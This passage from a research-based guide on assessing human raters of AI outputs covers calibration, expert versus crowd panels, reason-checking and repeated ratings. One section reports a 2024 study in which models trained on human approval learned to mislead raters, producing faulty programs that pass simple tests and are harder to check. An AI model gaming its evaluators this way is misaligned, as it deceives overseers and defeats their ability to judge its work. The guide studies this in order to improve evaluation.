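Ruth and Jonas have almost the same skill, but which of them looks more accurate depends on how common flaws are. Developers often put many flawed outputs in a test set to get more information from each item. Jonas would score higher on a set like that, even though Ruth would make fewer mistakes in the real work.

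The distinction also affects what to do about a rater who misses half the flaws. Ruth could catch more of them by flagging whenever she has a doubt, if the developer accepts more false alarms. But a rater who flags 50% of flawed explanations and 40% of sound ones has a d′ of only 0.25, so changing the threshold won't help much.

The formula assumes that impressions follow a normal curve and vary equally for flawed and sound items. A precise estimate also requires a fair number of gold items. If Ruth's 50% comes from 20 flawed explanations, her true hit rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%, which puts her d′ between about 1.1 and 2.2 even if we know her false-alarm rate exactly.

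### Scoring confidence

Raters can also state how sure they are, and gold items show whether that confidence is justified. A common measure is the *Brier score*:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the statement turns out to be true and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. Suppose three raters each judge ten explanations, of which six are free of false statements, and state the probability that each one is sound:

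| Rater | Stated for the six sound ones | Stated for the four flawed ones | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| Jonas | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Ruth | 80% | 20% | 0.04 |

Ines is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Jonas is perfectly calibrated, because his confidence matches the 60% of explanations that are sound, but he can't tell which ones they are. Ruth is underconfident, but she has by far the best score because she can tell the sound explanations from the unsound ones.

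The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means raters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an explanation has a 60% chance of being sound can expect a score of 0.24 by reporting 60%, and a worse score of 0.40 by claiming to be certain it is sound.

Payment schemes don't always have this property. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked students to judge AI-written computer programs and state their confidence. The pay for each judgment was:

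| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Expected pay for someone 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 | $5.80 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | $3.20 |
| 50% | $2 | $2 | $2.00 |

A student who was only 60% sure would earn the most by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage answers of 50%, and they warn readers not to treat the stated confidence as a true probability.

### Models trained on human approval

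Wen and colleagues studied what happens to raters when a model learns from human approval. They compared models before and after such training on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

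| Task | Raters wrong, before | Raters wrong, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model trained on ratings of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, model trained on general chatbot votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points and barely changed how often the models were right. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes in the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the programs after training.

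The programs had become harder to judge, so the rise in false approvals need not mean that raters had become more lenient. Before training, a faulty program typically failed the first test a student wrote for it, but after training, some faulty programs passed every test the students wrote and were also harder to read. Because students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, Wen and colleagues had designed the training to reward any program that passed the two simplest tests available. When they rewarded correctness instead, the resulting model misled raters far less often.

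The models were small and based on 2023 releases, and raters had very little time, so the percentages don't show how often people misjudge current models. The experiment is better evidence that training on raters' approval can improve the few things they check without improving the rest of the work.

### Confident style

The wording of an answer can by itself hide mistakes from raters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* gave 2023 models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers, who were allowed to look things up, then marked factual errors in the answers, and the paper's three authors carefully checked a sample of the same answers.

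| Hidden instruction | Answers crowdworkers marked as false | Answers the authors marked as false |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' figures rank the three styles in the opposite order to the authors' figures. Even if every flag was correct, the crowdworkers caught at most about 9% of the errors in the authoritative answers and 57% of those in the cautious ones. The authors' checks are an imperfect standard, because the authors could recognise the style and knew what they expected to find. It is also unclear from the totals whether an authoritative tone made errors harder to notice or made raters more reluctant to report them.

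### What people expect of a model

Raters also bring expectations. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models of different strengths. A web page first described the model either accurately or as stronger or weaker than it was, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. Everyone then used their model to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny meanings for sets of letters.

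Before using the model, people rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 if the page had oversold it and 4.79 if the page had undersold it. Using the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The quality of the finished work rose with the model's actual strength, and the page's description had no clear effect on that quality.

Morabito and colleagues then looked at what predicted how much a person's impression changed. Whether the model met expectations strongly predicted the change, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50 on two measures of impression. The quality of the work did not, with coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11.

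The second result is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5 scored the work and its scores correlated at only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Such a noisy measure of quality could easily make a real link between quality and impressions look close to zero. The effect of the description doesn't have this problem, because Morabito and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random.

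The study concludes that the votes behind public leaderboards partly measure expectations. Its participants knew, or thought they knew, which model they were using, whereas Arena counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names. The study gives good reason to hide names, but it doesn't show how much expectations affect votes when names are hidden.

Raters who aren't told which text is AI-generated may still guess, and their guesses can be linked to their ratings. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had 15 avid readers compare published translations of novels with versions by a team of AI agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. After reading about 30 pages of each, readers correctly identified the AI version in 17 of 30 cases, close to chance. They tended to prefer the version they thought was human. Their guess may have shaped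 their preference, or they may have disliked a version first and then assumed it was the AI's. Randomly labelling the versions "human" and "AI" would settle this, but asking for the guess before the preference wouldn't, because readers form both while they read.

### SummEval's two panels

For many qualities, there is no known answer to plant among the items being rated. Developers can still look for *independent evidence*, meaning evidence that doesn't come from the same raters. They can use a second panel, or check for a difference that should show up in the ratings, such as that between a good system and a bad one.

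The summaries in *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) allow both checks. The paper collected 1,600 summaries, one from each of 16 systems for each of 100 news articles. Five crowdworkers and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. The crowdworkers came from English-speaking countries and had at least 10,000 approved tasks each. Two of the experts had published papers on summarisation, and the third had written a thesis on it. Both groups had the same instructions.

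Some of their average scores for summaries of one story, about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover, looked like this:

| Summary | Quality | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and accurate | Fluency | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Says the incident was "caught on a manhole cover" | Factual consistency | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Says it was "caught on camera camera camera" | Fluency | 1.7 | 2.8 |

Fabbri and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, but it also appears in the dataset as a whole. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared the panels on each quality. The last three columns of the table give the share of the variation in a panel's average scores that depends on which system wrote the summary or which article it summarises.

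| Quality | Correlation, experts with crowd | Correlation, one crowdworker with the rest | Experts, by system | Crowd, by system | Crowd, by article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.040 | 0.627 | 30% | 0.6% | 13% |
| Factual consistency | 0.006 | 0.628 | 34% | 1.0% | 16% |
| Fluency | 0.052 | 0.618 | 24% | 1.2% | 11% |
| Relevance | 0.072 | 0.613 | 18% | 1.2% | 15% |

The expert and crowdworker panels barely agreed. Random error can't explain this, because each panel's average ratings were reliable. For coherence, the reliability was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. If both panels had measured the same thing with that much error, their averages would have correlated at about √(0.79 × 0.83) = 0.81.

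The columns on variation show where the experts and crowdworkers differed. If 1,600 scores were random, sorting them into 16 systems would explain about 0.9% of the variation by chance, and sorting them into 100 articles about 6%. The experts scored some systems much higher than others, but the crowdworkers' scores didn't depend on the system at all. The crowdworkers' scores did depend on the article, so they may have reacted to something that all the summaries of a story shared, such as its subject.

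That can explain only part of the crowdworkers' agreement. About 83% of the variation in their average scores is reliable, but the article accounts for at most 16% of the variation. Narayanan ruled out summary length and halo as explanations for the rest. The crowd's scores hardly correlated with length. Halo was slightly stronger among crowdworkers than experts, but if the crowdworkers had scored overall quality four times, their scores should have matched the experts' overall scores, and that correlation was only 0.068.

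A clerical error would also fit the numbers. If someone had attached each set of five crowd scores to the wrong summary of the right article, the crowdworkers would still agree with each other, but the link between their scores and the systems would disappear. Nothing indicates that this happened, but neither panel's reliability could rule it out.

The same automatic judge would look good or useless depending on which panel of raters it was compared with. Narayanan's largest judge, a model with 32 billion parameters, had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. Making the judge 64 times larger raised its average agreement with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55, but its agreement with the crowdworkers barely changed.

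The experts also followed a different procedure from the crowdworkers, so we can't simply conclude that the experts were right and the crowdworkers careless. After the first round, the experts' alpha was 0.41, lower than the crowd's 0.49. In a second round, they rechecked scores that were more than two points away from a colleague's, and they could see their colleagues' scores as they did so. Their alpha rose to 0.71. Some of that rise will have come from corrected slips and some from experts moving towards the majority, but we can't tell from the scores how much came from each.

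The second round probably didn't cause the whole gap between the panels, since it targeted only large disagreements. Comparing the crowdworkers with the experts' first-round scores would be a better test. That comparison would still involve only three experts and one dataset, too few to show how experts and crowdworkers differ in general. Narayanan examined 13 datasets and found that only SummEval allows this analysis for individual items. In the two DICES datasets, for example, separate groups of raters scored the same items, but all the answers came from a single model, so there are no systems to compare.

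Checking whether scores vary by system takes little effort, and a panel that fails this check can't be much use for ranking systems. Passing is weaker evidence, because raters who rewarded only length would also pass easily. The system accounts for 34% of the variation in summary length (after taking logarithms), an even larger share than it does for the experts' scores.

### Professional translators and crowdworkers

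Translation offers a cleaner comparison, because professionals and crowdworkers used the same 0-to-6 scale and the professionals didn't revise their scores together. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had both groups score ten sets of translations in each of two language pairs. The sets included machine translations and work by human translators. Here are some of the averages, with each one's rank among the ten:

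| Translation | Crowdworkers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, human B | 5.31 (1st) | 5.16 (1st) |
| English to German, human paraphrase | 5.04 (5th) | 4.32 (3rd) |
| English to German, machine (Tohoku) | 5.11 (3rd) | 3.95 (4th) |
| Chinese to English, human A | 5.09 (2nd) | 4.34 (1st) |
| Chinese to English, human B | 5.03 (7th) | 4.29 (2nd) |
| Chinese to English, machine (THUNLP) | 5.11 (1st) | 3.98 (7th) |

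The crowdworkers' average scores for English to German were all within half a point of each other, while the professionals' spanned nearly two points. The translators who wrote the paraphrase had reworded the text as much as they could while keeping its meaning. Crowdworkers ranked the paraphrase below two machine translations, while professionals ranked it above all the machine translations. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers favour literal translations because they are easier to check.

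Independent evidence also favoured the professionals. A separate group of six translators marked individual errors instead of giving scores, with each major error counting five points and most minor errors one. Their ranking of the systems was almost exactly the same as the first group's. Two groups using different methods are unlikely to make the same random mistakes, though they could share tastes common to their profession.

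The two professional groups agreed much less on single passages, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. Individual translators' error counts also varied, by roughly 20% either side of the average for German and 30% for Chinese. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) also found that people struggle to mark detailed errors consistently. Expert labels that are good enough to rank systems can still be unreliable as known answers for single sentences.

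Machine translation has improved greatly since 2021, so those rankings are out of date, but the choice of judge still matters. In a study by Ferstler and colleagues, readers compared passages of about 300 words side by side and preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 choices. Every automatic measure the study tried, including AI judges, favoured the machine translation.

### Expert and lay ratings of emotional support

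When experts supply the standard, signal detection analysis can show whether lay raters lack skill or just use a different threshold. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who were upset. Two clinically trained raters and 94 members of the public looked for three behaviours: comforting the person, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the person's view of what happened and who was to blame. About three members of the public rated each reply, and the study used their majority judgment.

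Chi and colleagues stress that the public detected only 60% of the endorsement that both experts had identified. Their figures also give the rate of false alarms, so d′ and the threshold follow from the same formula as before:

| Behaviour | Detected when present | Reported when absent | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 86% | 41% | 1.31 | 0.23 |
| Another view | 67% | 20% | 1.28 | 0.84 |
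| Endorsement | 60% | 14% | 1.33 | 1.08 |

The public seems to have been about equally good at recognising all three behaviours but more reluctant to report endorsement. If so, telling raters to report endorsement whenever they suspect it might catch more cases but also produce more false alarms. Teaching them what endorsement is might help less than the headline figure suggests.

The estimate of d′ is rough. The 60% comes from 18 of 30 cases, and its 95% confidence interval of 42% to 75% would alone allow a d′ between about 0.9 and 1.8. The standard is uncertain too, because the experts' agreement with each other was only 0.40 on endorsement, compared with 0.80 on comfort. Counting only the cases on which both experts agreed probably removed the hardest ones.

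The public also rated how helpful each reply was. Replies that GPT-5.6 wrote as a friend contained more endorsement than those it wrote as a therapist, but they got almost the same helpfulness score, 2.87 compared with 2.78 out of 4. The similar scores aren't necessarily a rater error, because some people may have noticed that a reply took the writer's side and thought a friend should do that. A developer who wants to limit endorsement has to ask raters about it directly, because the helpfulness score won't show it.

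## Asking raters for reasons and letting them discuss

A developer can't check Jonas's 2 for explanation B or Ruth's 4 against a known answer, but can still ask them why they chose those scores. A score is unlikely to be a slip if other careful people agree that the rater's reason supports it, but it probably was a slip if the rater later rereads the reason and no longer believes it.

Suppose four raters score B and write down their reasons. A month later, each rater sees all four reasons without names and judges whether each reason supports its score. The fourth rater, Omar, believes that trapped air keeps ice afloat.

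| Rater | Score | Reason | Own verdict later | Others' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 5 | "Vivid, and everything in it is true" | Reject | Reject |
| Jonas | 2 | "One false sentence, and far too long" | Accept | Accept |
| Ruth | 4 | "One false sentence, but I'd remember the marbles" | Accept | Accept |
| Omar | 5 | "It rightly mentions the air in the ice" | Accept | Reject |

Ines withdraws her score, so it was an error. Jonas would never give B a 4, but he can see why someone who values the marbles would, so his score and Ruth's both stand. Omar's 5 is also an error, but we can tell only from the other raters' verdicts.

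### The VariErr experiment

In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on natural language inference, a task in which raters decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used 500 pairs from a collection of statement pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed. The four raters were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author.

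1. Each rater worked alone, gave every pair one or more labels, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. They could also answer "I don't know". This produced 1,933 reasons.
2. At least a month later, the same raters saw all the labels and reasons for each pair without names. Their own were among them, and they might or might not remember which.
3. For every reason, each rater judged whether it made sense for its label, which produced 7,732 judgments.

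A label counts as an error unless at least one of the raters who gave it still accepts their own reason for it.

In one pair, the first statement says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5.

| Label | Given by | Own verdict later | Others' verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows | One rater | Reject | All three reject | Error |
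| Neither | Two raters | Both accept | All accept | Valid |
| Contradicts | One rater | Reject | Two of three accept | Error |

The 500 pairs had 878 different labels, of which 129, or 14.7%, were errors by this rule. The other 749 averaged 1.5 labels per pair, so a lot of the disagreement remained. The paper also says that raters identified errors in 188 pairs. There were too few wrong labels for 188 pairs to have one each, so the 188 probably includes every pair with at least one rejected reason. Because the same people judged the pairs twice, Chew and colleagues could later use the data to study stable differences between raters.

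If the verdict of the other three raters had been used instead, 236 labels (27%) would have failed. Some of the extra failures may be mistakes that the raters who made them still believe, like Omar's, and others may be sound readings that the majority didn't share.

Excluding the labels that raters had themselves withdrawn raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50, and excluding those that other raters had rejected raised it to 0.69. The 0.69 is weak evidence of better labels, because removing whatever the majority rejects raises agreement even if the majority is wrong.

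### Finding the errors automatically

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether automatic methods could find the 129 errors without a second round. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision, which summarises the whole ranking, is 100% if all the errors come first and about 15% if the order is random.

| How the method ranks labels | Errors in the top 100 | Average precision |
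|---|---|---|
| At random | 15 | 14.7% |
| Datamaps: a small model finds the label improbable throughout its training | 24 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4 finds the written reasons unconvincing | 46 | 31.3% |
| Few of the four raters chose the label | 42 | 40.8% |
| Other raters seldom accepted the reasons | 47 | 46.5% |

Deleting the 100 labels that GPT-4 ranked as most likely to be errors would have removed 46 errors and 54 valid labels. At least 43 of those valid labels came from pairs with more than one valid answer, so most of GPT-4's false alarms were cases of genuine disagreement, which the method is supposed to protect.

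Counting how many raters chose a label identified errors nearly as well as asking people to judge the reasons. Using Datamaps to break ties in that count did even better, with an average precision of 50.4%, although neither method uses the reasons. Both methods did well partly because a label that three raters chose is an error only if all three withdraw it, so popular labels are rarely classed as errors.

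In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had language models write reasons for every possible label and then score them. The best set-up, using Llama 3.3 70B, reached an average precision of 26.8%, better than Datamaps but worse than GPT-4 a year earlier. GPT-4 had an advantage because it could read the raters' own reasons.

Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing errors from training data improves a model. They trained two small models to predict how 100 crowdworkers had labelled other pairs. Removing the errors that the raters had identified lowered the F1 score, here calculated on labels instead of words, from 0.58 to 0.55 for the first model and from 0.62 to 0.61 for the second. Removing the labels that AI models rejected raised it to as much as 0.64 for the first and 0.68 for the second. Neither kind of removal consistently improved results on another measure, which compares the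 full spread of labels.

This doesn't show that the AI models were better at spotting errors. The crowdworkers made slips too, so a model trained on cleaner labels may match their labels less well. The AI models in both studies are now old, and newer ones would probably rank the labels better. But even a perfect ranking would only predict which labels people withdraw, and Omar never withdraws his.

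### Rechecking AI translations

A second look also helps when people rate AI outputs. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in translated news articles, nearly all of them translated by machine. The translators then reviewed a finished set of marks, either their own, another translator's or an AI system's, without being told whose it was.

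| Changes, as a share of the earlier marks | Own marks | Colleague's marks | AI system's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English: deleted | 11% | 25% | 29% |
| Chinese to English: added | 30% | 59% | 174% |
| English to German: deleted | 10% | 21% | 25% |
| English to German: added | 41% | 55% | 202% |

When translators reviewed their own work, they added about three to four times as many marks as they deleted, so most of their slips were things they had missed, as Ines missed the sentence about air. Asking her only whether she stands by her reason might not reveal what she missed, so she also needs to reread the explanation.

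Reviewing also made separate groups of translators agree more. Their agreement on which of two translations was better rose from about 0.53 to 0.57 for Chinese to English, and from about 0.57 to 0.65 for English to German. The groups had no members in common and didn't see each other's marks, so they can't have agreed by copying.

### Which disagreements discussion resolves

Conversation could answer questions that a written reason may leave open. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, let 316 crowdworkers discuss their disagreements by text chat. One task was to decide whether product reviews were sarcastic. The other was to use official definitions to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place.

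The workers first labelled ten texts alone and highlighted their evidence. The researchers then formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two about a text. Each group discussed its text in two rounds under pseudonyms. Afterwards, each member privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable". A disagreement counted as resolved if the whole group chose the same label. After some workers dropped out, 206 groups had two members against one and 102 had one against one.

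Members also said what they thought had caused the disagreement. The table converts the study's results into odds. A value below 1 means groups were less likely to resolve the disagreement.

| Difference between groups | Odds of resolving it |
|---|---|
| All members, rather than none, say it depends on personal taste | 0.12 |
| All, rather than none, say people define the category differently | 0.23 |
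| All, rather than none, say the text has evidence for both sides | 0.23 |
| Two against one, rather than one against one | 0.51 |

These results suggest that discussion could correct Ines's score but would probably not change Jonas's or Ruth's. However, the members named the causes after the discussion, so a group may have called the question a matter of taste because it had just failed to agree. The type of task made no clear difference, and disagreements about sarcasm were no less likely to end in agreement than those about people and places.

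On the sentences with known answers, workers were more accurate after discussion. Two small comparison groups, of 24 and 26 people, reconsidered their labels without discussion and didn't clearly improve, even though one group saw how others had voted. Exchanging arguments therefore seems to have helped more than reconsidering labels or seeing others' votes.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Schaekermann and colleagues left out answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable", which would raise the score if people who had been wrong chose that option more often than people who had been right. *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) recalculated accuracy from the same data for 21 sentences and found a rise from 47.2% to only 48.9%. That count included some labels that nobody had needed to discuss, which would make the gain look smaller.

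A longer argument may help more. The system in *Cicero* (2019), which has crowdworkers argue over several turns, raised accuracy on the same kind of sentences by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems with more limited exchanges. *Cicero* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that accuracy in a word-association game rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. The workers were also trained in how to argue, and both tasks have right answers that can be supported with a good argument.

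### Discussing a rating with an AI

Live discussion is slow, and the 2018 study could take a worker up to four hours. Khadar and colleagues replaced the other workers with a chatbot that asked people for evidence, definitions and possible counterexamples. The 133 participants took about 20 minutes on average. On the sentences with known answers, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 64.8%, or eight more correct labels out of 71.

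That improvement may have come mostly from people becoming more doubtful in general, rather than reasoning better. A chatbot that keeps asking for evidence could easily have that effect, and nearly all the new correct labels were "not stated". "Not stated" was the right answer for 63% of those 71 labels, so someone who always gave that answer would have done almost as well.

The chats also made people much more confident, raising the share of labels they were "very sure" about from 58% to 85% across both tasks. One participant felt more confident because the chatbot had understood their explanation. Ines might feel the same after a chatbot politely summarised her reasons for giving B a 5.

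*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) had AI models debate in place of two experts. The experts had disagreed about 336 utterances and later reached a consensus on each. Even when the models started from the experts' original labels, their debates matched only about half of the consensus decisions. If the experts usually settled on one of their two original labels, choosing between those labels at random would have matched about as many.

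### When a senior rater decides

Many projects need a single score for each output. One way to get it is *adjudication*, in which a senior rater decides whenever two raters disagree. Suppose each of two raters correctly judges whether an explanation contains a false statement 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 32% of the explanations, and a senior rater who is right on 90% of those will get 3.2% of the total wrong. The two raters will both be wrong on another 4%, which the senior rater never sees. The final error rate is therefore 7.2%, compared with 20% for a single rater.

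Adjudication relies on disagreement to reveal mistakes. If the two raters always missed the same sentences, nothing would reach the senior rater and the error rate would stay at 20%. Adjudication also relies on the senior rater being more accurate, which has no clear meaning on a question of taste. If Ruth has the final word on overall scores, she will settle every dispute in favor of the vivid explanation.

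Projects with limited resources often have the two raters negotiate a score instead, because this doesn't require a third person, as Trace, Janssen and Meier (2017) note in *Measuring the impact of rater negotiation in writing performance assessment*. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of AI advice, used this method. Its two authors each scored all 4,134 answers. When their scores on a dimension differed by two points or more, they reread the requirements for that scenario, exchanged written justifications, agreed on a final score and recorded their rationale. The final score could be one that neither had given at first.

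The two raters can use written requirements to settle the dispute. Jonas and Ruth have no such requirements for overall quality, and their scores differ by two points on both explanations. They might compromise on a 4 for A and a 3 for B, although neither had given A a 4 or B a 3. A would then win, and unless the project also keeps the original scores, nobody could tell that Ruth preferred B.

### Reasons invented afterwards

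People can produce a convincing reason for a rating they never gave. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. In four of each person's comparisons, the explanation page secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People noticed 9% of the 200 swaps.

In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the "morning star". A participant chose an answer that mentioned the planet Venus, but the next page showed one that called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised the second answer for its "specific and accurate information". When participants didn't notice a swap, their explanations were on average as long as those for answers they had actually chosen, and took as long to write.

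The experiment shows that a fluent reason is poor evidence that a rater chose carefully, but not that people would defend a slip if they saw both answers again. The page showed only one answer, so some people may have trusted the website and described the text in front of them. Others wrote reasons that matched their original choice, and 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness.

Showing both answers while the rater writes would remove the conditions that made the swaps easy to miss. A delay may also help by giving raters time to forget why they wanted to defend a rating. After at least a month, VariErr's raters withdrew or no longer clearly accepted 11% of their own reasons, so they didn't defend everything. But no comparison group reviewed its reasons immediately, so it is unclear how much the delay contributed.

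Letting other people judge the reasons is the most direct safeguard, and the table of detection methods offers some support for it. The other raters didn't know who had written what, but their verdicts still predicted which labels the original raters would withdraw better than GPT-4 did.

### Sound ratings with poor reasons

A rater may also judge well but explain the judgment badly. If Ruth had written only "It just works better", the others might have rejected her reason even though she had chosen her 4 just as carefully.

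VariErr's rule gives some protection because it keeps a label if any rater who chose it still accepts their own reason. This helps popular views more than unusual ones, which may have been chosen by only one rater. Only one rater chose "contradicts" for the newspaper pair, and the label was counted as an error when that rater withdrew it, although two others found the reason acceptable. The rater may have noticed a real mistake or may have been too hard on a reasonable answer.

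A safer procedure is to ask the rater another question when a reason is rejected. Someone could ask Ruth which part of B works better and for whom. Zuo and colleagues similarly suggest keeping labels with poorly rated reasons as ambiguous cases for further review. None of these experiments measured how many sound ratings such follow-up would save, which would require knowing which ratings were sound.

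### Following the group

In a discussion, Jonas might raise his 2 to a 4 because Ruth sounds certain, or because he is tired of arguing. Their scores would then match even though neither rater had learned anything. This may have happened with some of the SummEval experts' revised scores.

In the 2018 chat study, group members labelled the texts alone first, chatted under pseudonyms, chose their final labels privately and could call a disagreement irresolvable. Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that these safeguards discourage groupthink, because groups split two against one adopted the majority's label only about half the time. This is weak evidence, because the other half includes every group that failed to agree, and the study had no comparison group without the safeguards to show how often the majority would otherwise have won. The workers also had a reason to agree, since the study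 offered a bonus when the whole group chose the correct answer.

In that study, when one member wrote much more than another, groups were more likely to agree, and their agreed labels were more likely to be correct. The members who wrote more may have been the ones with good evidence. Agreed labels were more likely to be wrong when workers said the question required expertise they lacked.

Riley and colleagues tested more directly whether reviewers accept the marks they are shown. They added false error marks to two documents at places where none of the three original translators had found a problem. Reviewers left 13% of these marks unchanged in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German. Most reviewers kept a smaller share than these averages, but one kept 79%. Hiding who made a mark therefore doesn't stop a reviewer from deferring to it. Planting a few false marks or reasons can at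 least identify the people who accept almost anything.

Recording minority views protects the data even if some raters give in. Xu and colleagues compare this with courts, which issue one binding ruling but also publish the dissenting opinions. They propose, but don't test, publishing a project's final score together with every rater's original score and reason. This works only if raters write down their views before the discussion, since a rater who has already given in may have no dissent to record.

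### Explanations and style

Weber-Genzel and colleagues believe their method would work for other tasks but say they can't be sure without trying it. It should transfer most easily to the factual parts of an explanation. For example, Ines can recheck her claim that everything in B is true, and others can check it too.

Reasons about style are harder to use than reasons about inference labels. Each inference label has a definition, so a good reason can support one label and rule out another. "I'd remember the marbles" supports a high score, but it doesn't explain why Ruth chose a 4 rather than a 5. It is also hard to reject, because nobody else knows what Ruth will remember. If raters accept every sincere preference, they will also accept "clear and engaging" from someone who writes that about everything.

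The reasons could be more informative if raters answered two questions about each one, though this version is untested. They would first say whether the reason describes the text correctly, and then whether they would give the same score for that reason. Jonas would say that Ruth's reason for giving a 4 describes the text correctly but that he would not give the same score for it, which suggests a genuine disagreement. He would answer no to both questions about Omar's reason for giving a 5.

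Discussion can help with matters of style even when nobody changes a score. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) selects cases where people's views differ, rather than cases that are themselves unclear, and asks the group to write a guideline for similar cases. Jonas and Ruth might agree that comparisons are worth the extra words for children but not for engineers. Their original scores for B would still differ, but the next raters would know which reader to have in mind.

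VariErr's raters spent about 26 hours each on the first round and 15 on the second, or about 20 minutes of work per pair of short statements. Judging long answers would take longer. A developer could save time by collecting reasons for only a random sample of ratings and using it to estimate how many disagreements are errors.

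## Repeated ratings and the sources of variance

Asking Ruth to rate explanation B again is less work than collecting her reasons and having other people judge them. If she gave B a 4 because she values the marbles, she will probably give it about a 4 again, but if she was tired or pressed the wrong key, the second score will probably be different.

A single round of ratings can't separate these cases, because you can't tell from one score how much is Ruth's stable view and how much is error. Recruiting more raters doesn't help, because each new person's score also mixes a stable view with error. The HealthBench data can't separate the two either, since each physician judged each case only once.

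### What a second rating adds

Suppose many raters score many explanations twice, a few weeks apart, and the variance of the scores comes from three sources:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between explanations that raters in general see | 50% |
| Stable differences in how each rater sees each explanation | 30% |
| Noise, which changes every time | 20% |

The correlation between two sets of scores is the proportion of variance that comes from sources they share. Ruth's and Jonas's scores share only the first source, so they correlate at 0.5. Ruth's two sets of scores share the first two sources, so they correlate at 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The 0.3 difference is stable disagreement between raters, and the remaining 0.2 is noise.

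After one round, the developer would know only that Ruth's and Jonas's ratings correlate at 0.5. They would also correlate at 0.5 if the other half of the variance were all noise or all stable disagreement. The correlation between Ruth's own ratings from two rounds would be 0.5 if it were all noise and 1 if it were all stable disagreement.

*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* reports correlations of both kinds. People rated faces in two blocks, and the last three columns here follow from the first two:

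| Rating | One person with themself | Two people | Shared | Stable and personal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.87 | 0.79 | 79% | 8% | 13% |
| Dominance | 0.62 | 0.37 | 37% | 25% | 38% |

Nearly everyone used the same standard to rate gender. Personal views mattered much more for dominance, but noise still caused more disagreement than personal views did.

### Adding severity

Raters can also differ in severity. Suppose these differences add 25 units of variance to the 100 above. The correlations stay at 0.5 and 0.8, but absolute agreement drops from 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 to 50 ÷ 125 = 0.4. The drop matters if the developer publishes every explanation that scores at least 4, but not if the same raters score everything and the developer only wants a ranking.

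A repeat rating can show that a rater is consistently severe, but not why. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* points out that someone who gives low scores for attractiveness may find fewer voices attractive or use the scale differently. Either tendency would show up again in a second round, so the paper counts only disagreements about particular voices as personal taste.

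### Generalizability theory

*Generalizability theory* extends this calculation to any number of sources of variance. It estimates how well a score would generalize to other conditions the researcher considers equally acceptable, such as a different rater or day. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using AI models to rate language learners' responses, explains the main terms. The *object of measurement* is what the scores should tell apart, here the explanations. A *facet* is a condition that could have been different, such as the rater or the occasion.

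The analysis has two stages. A *G study* estimates how much variance comes from each source, and a *D study* uses those estimates to predict the reliability of other designs. With the invented figures above, if k raters each score every explanation m times,

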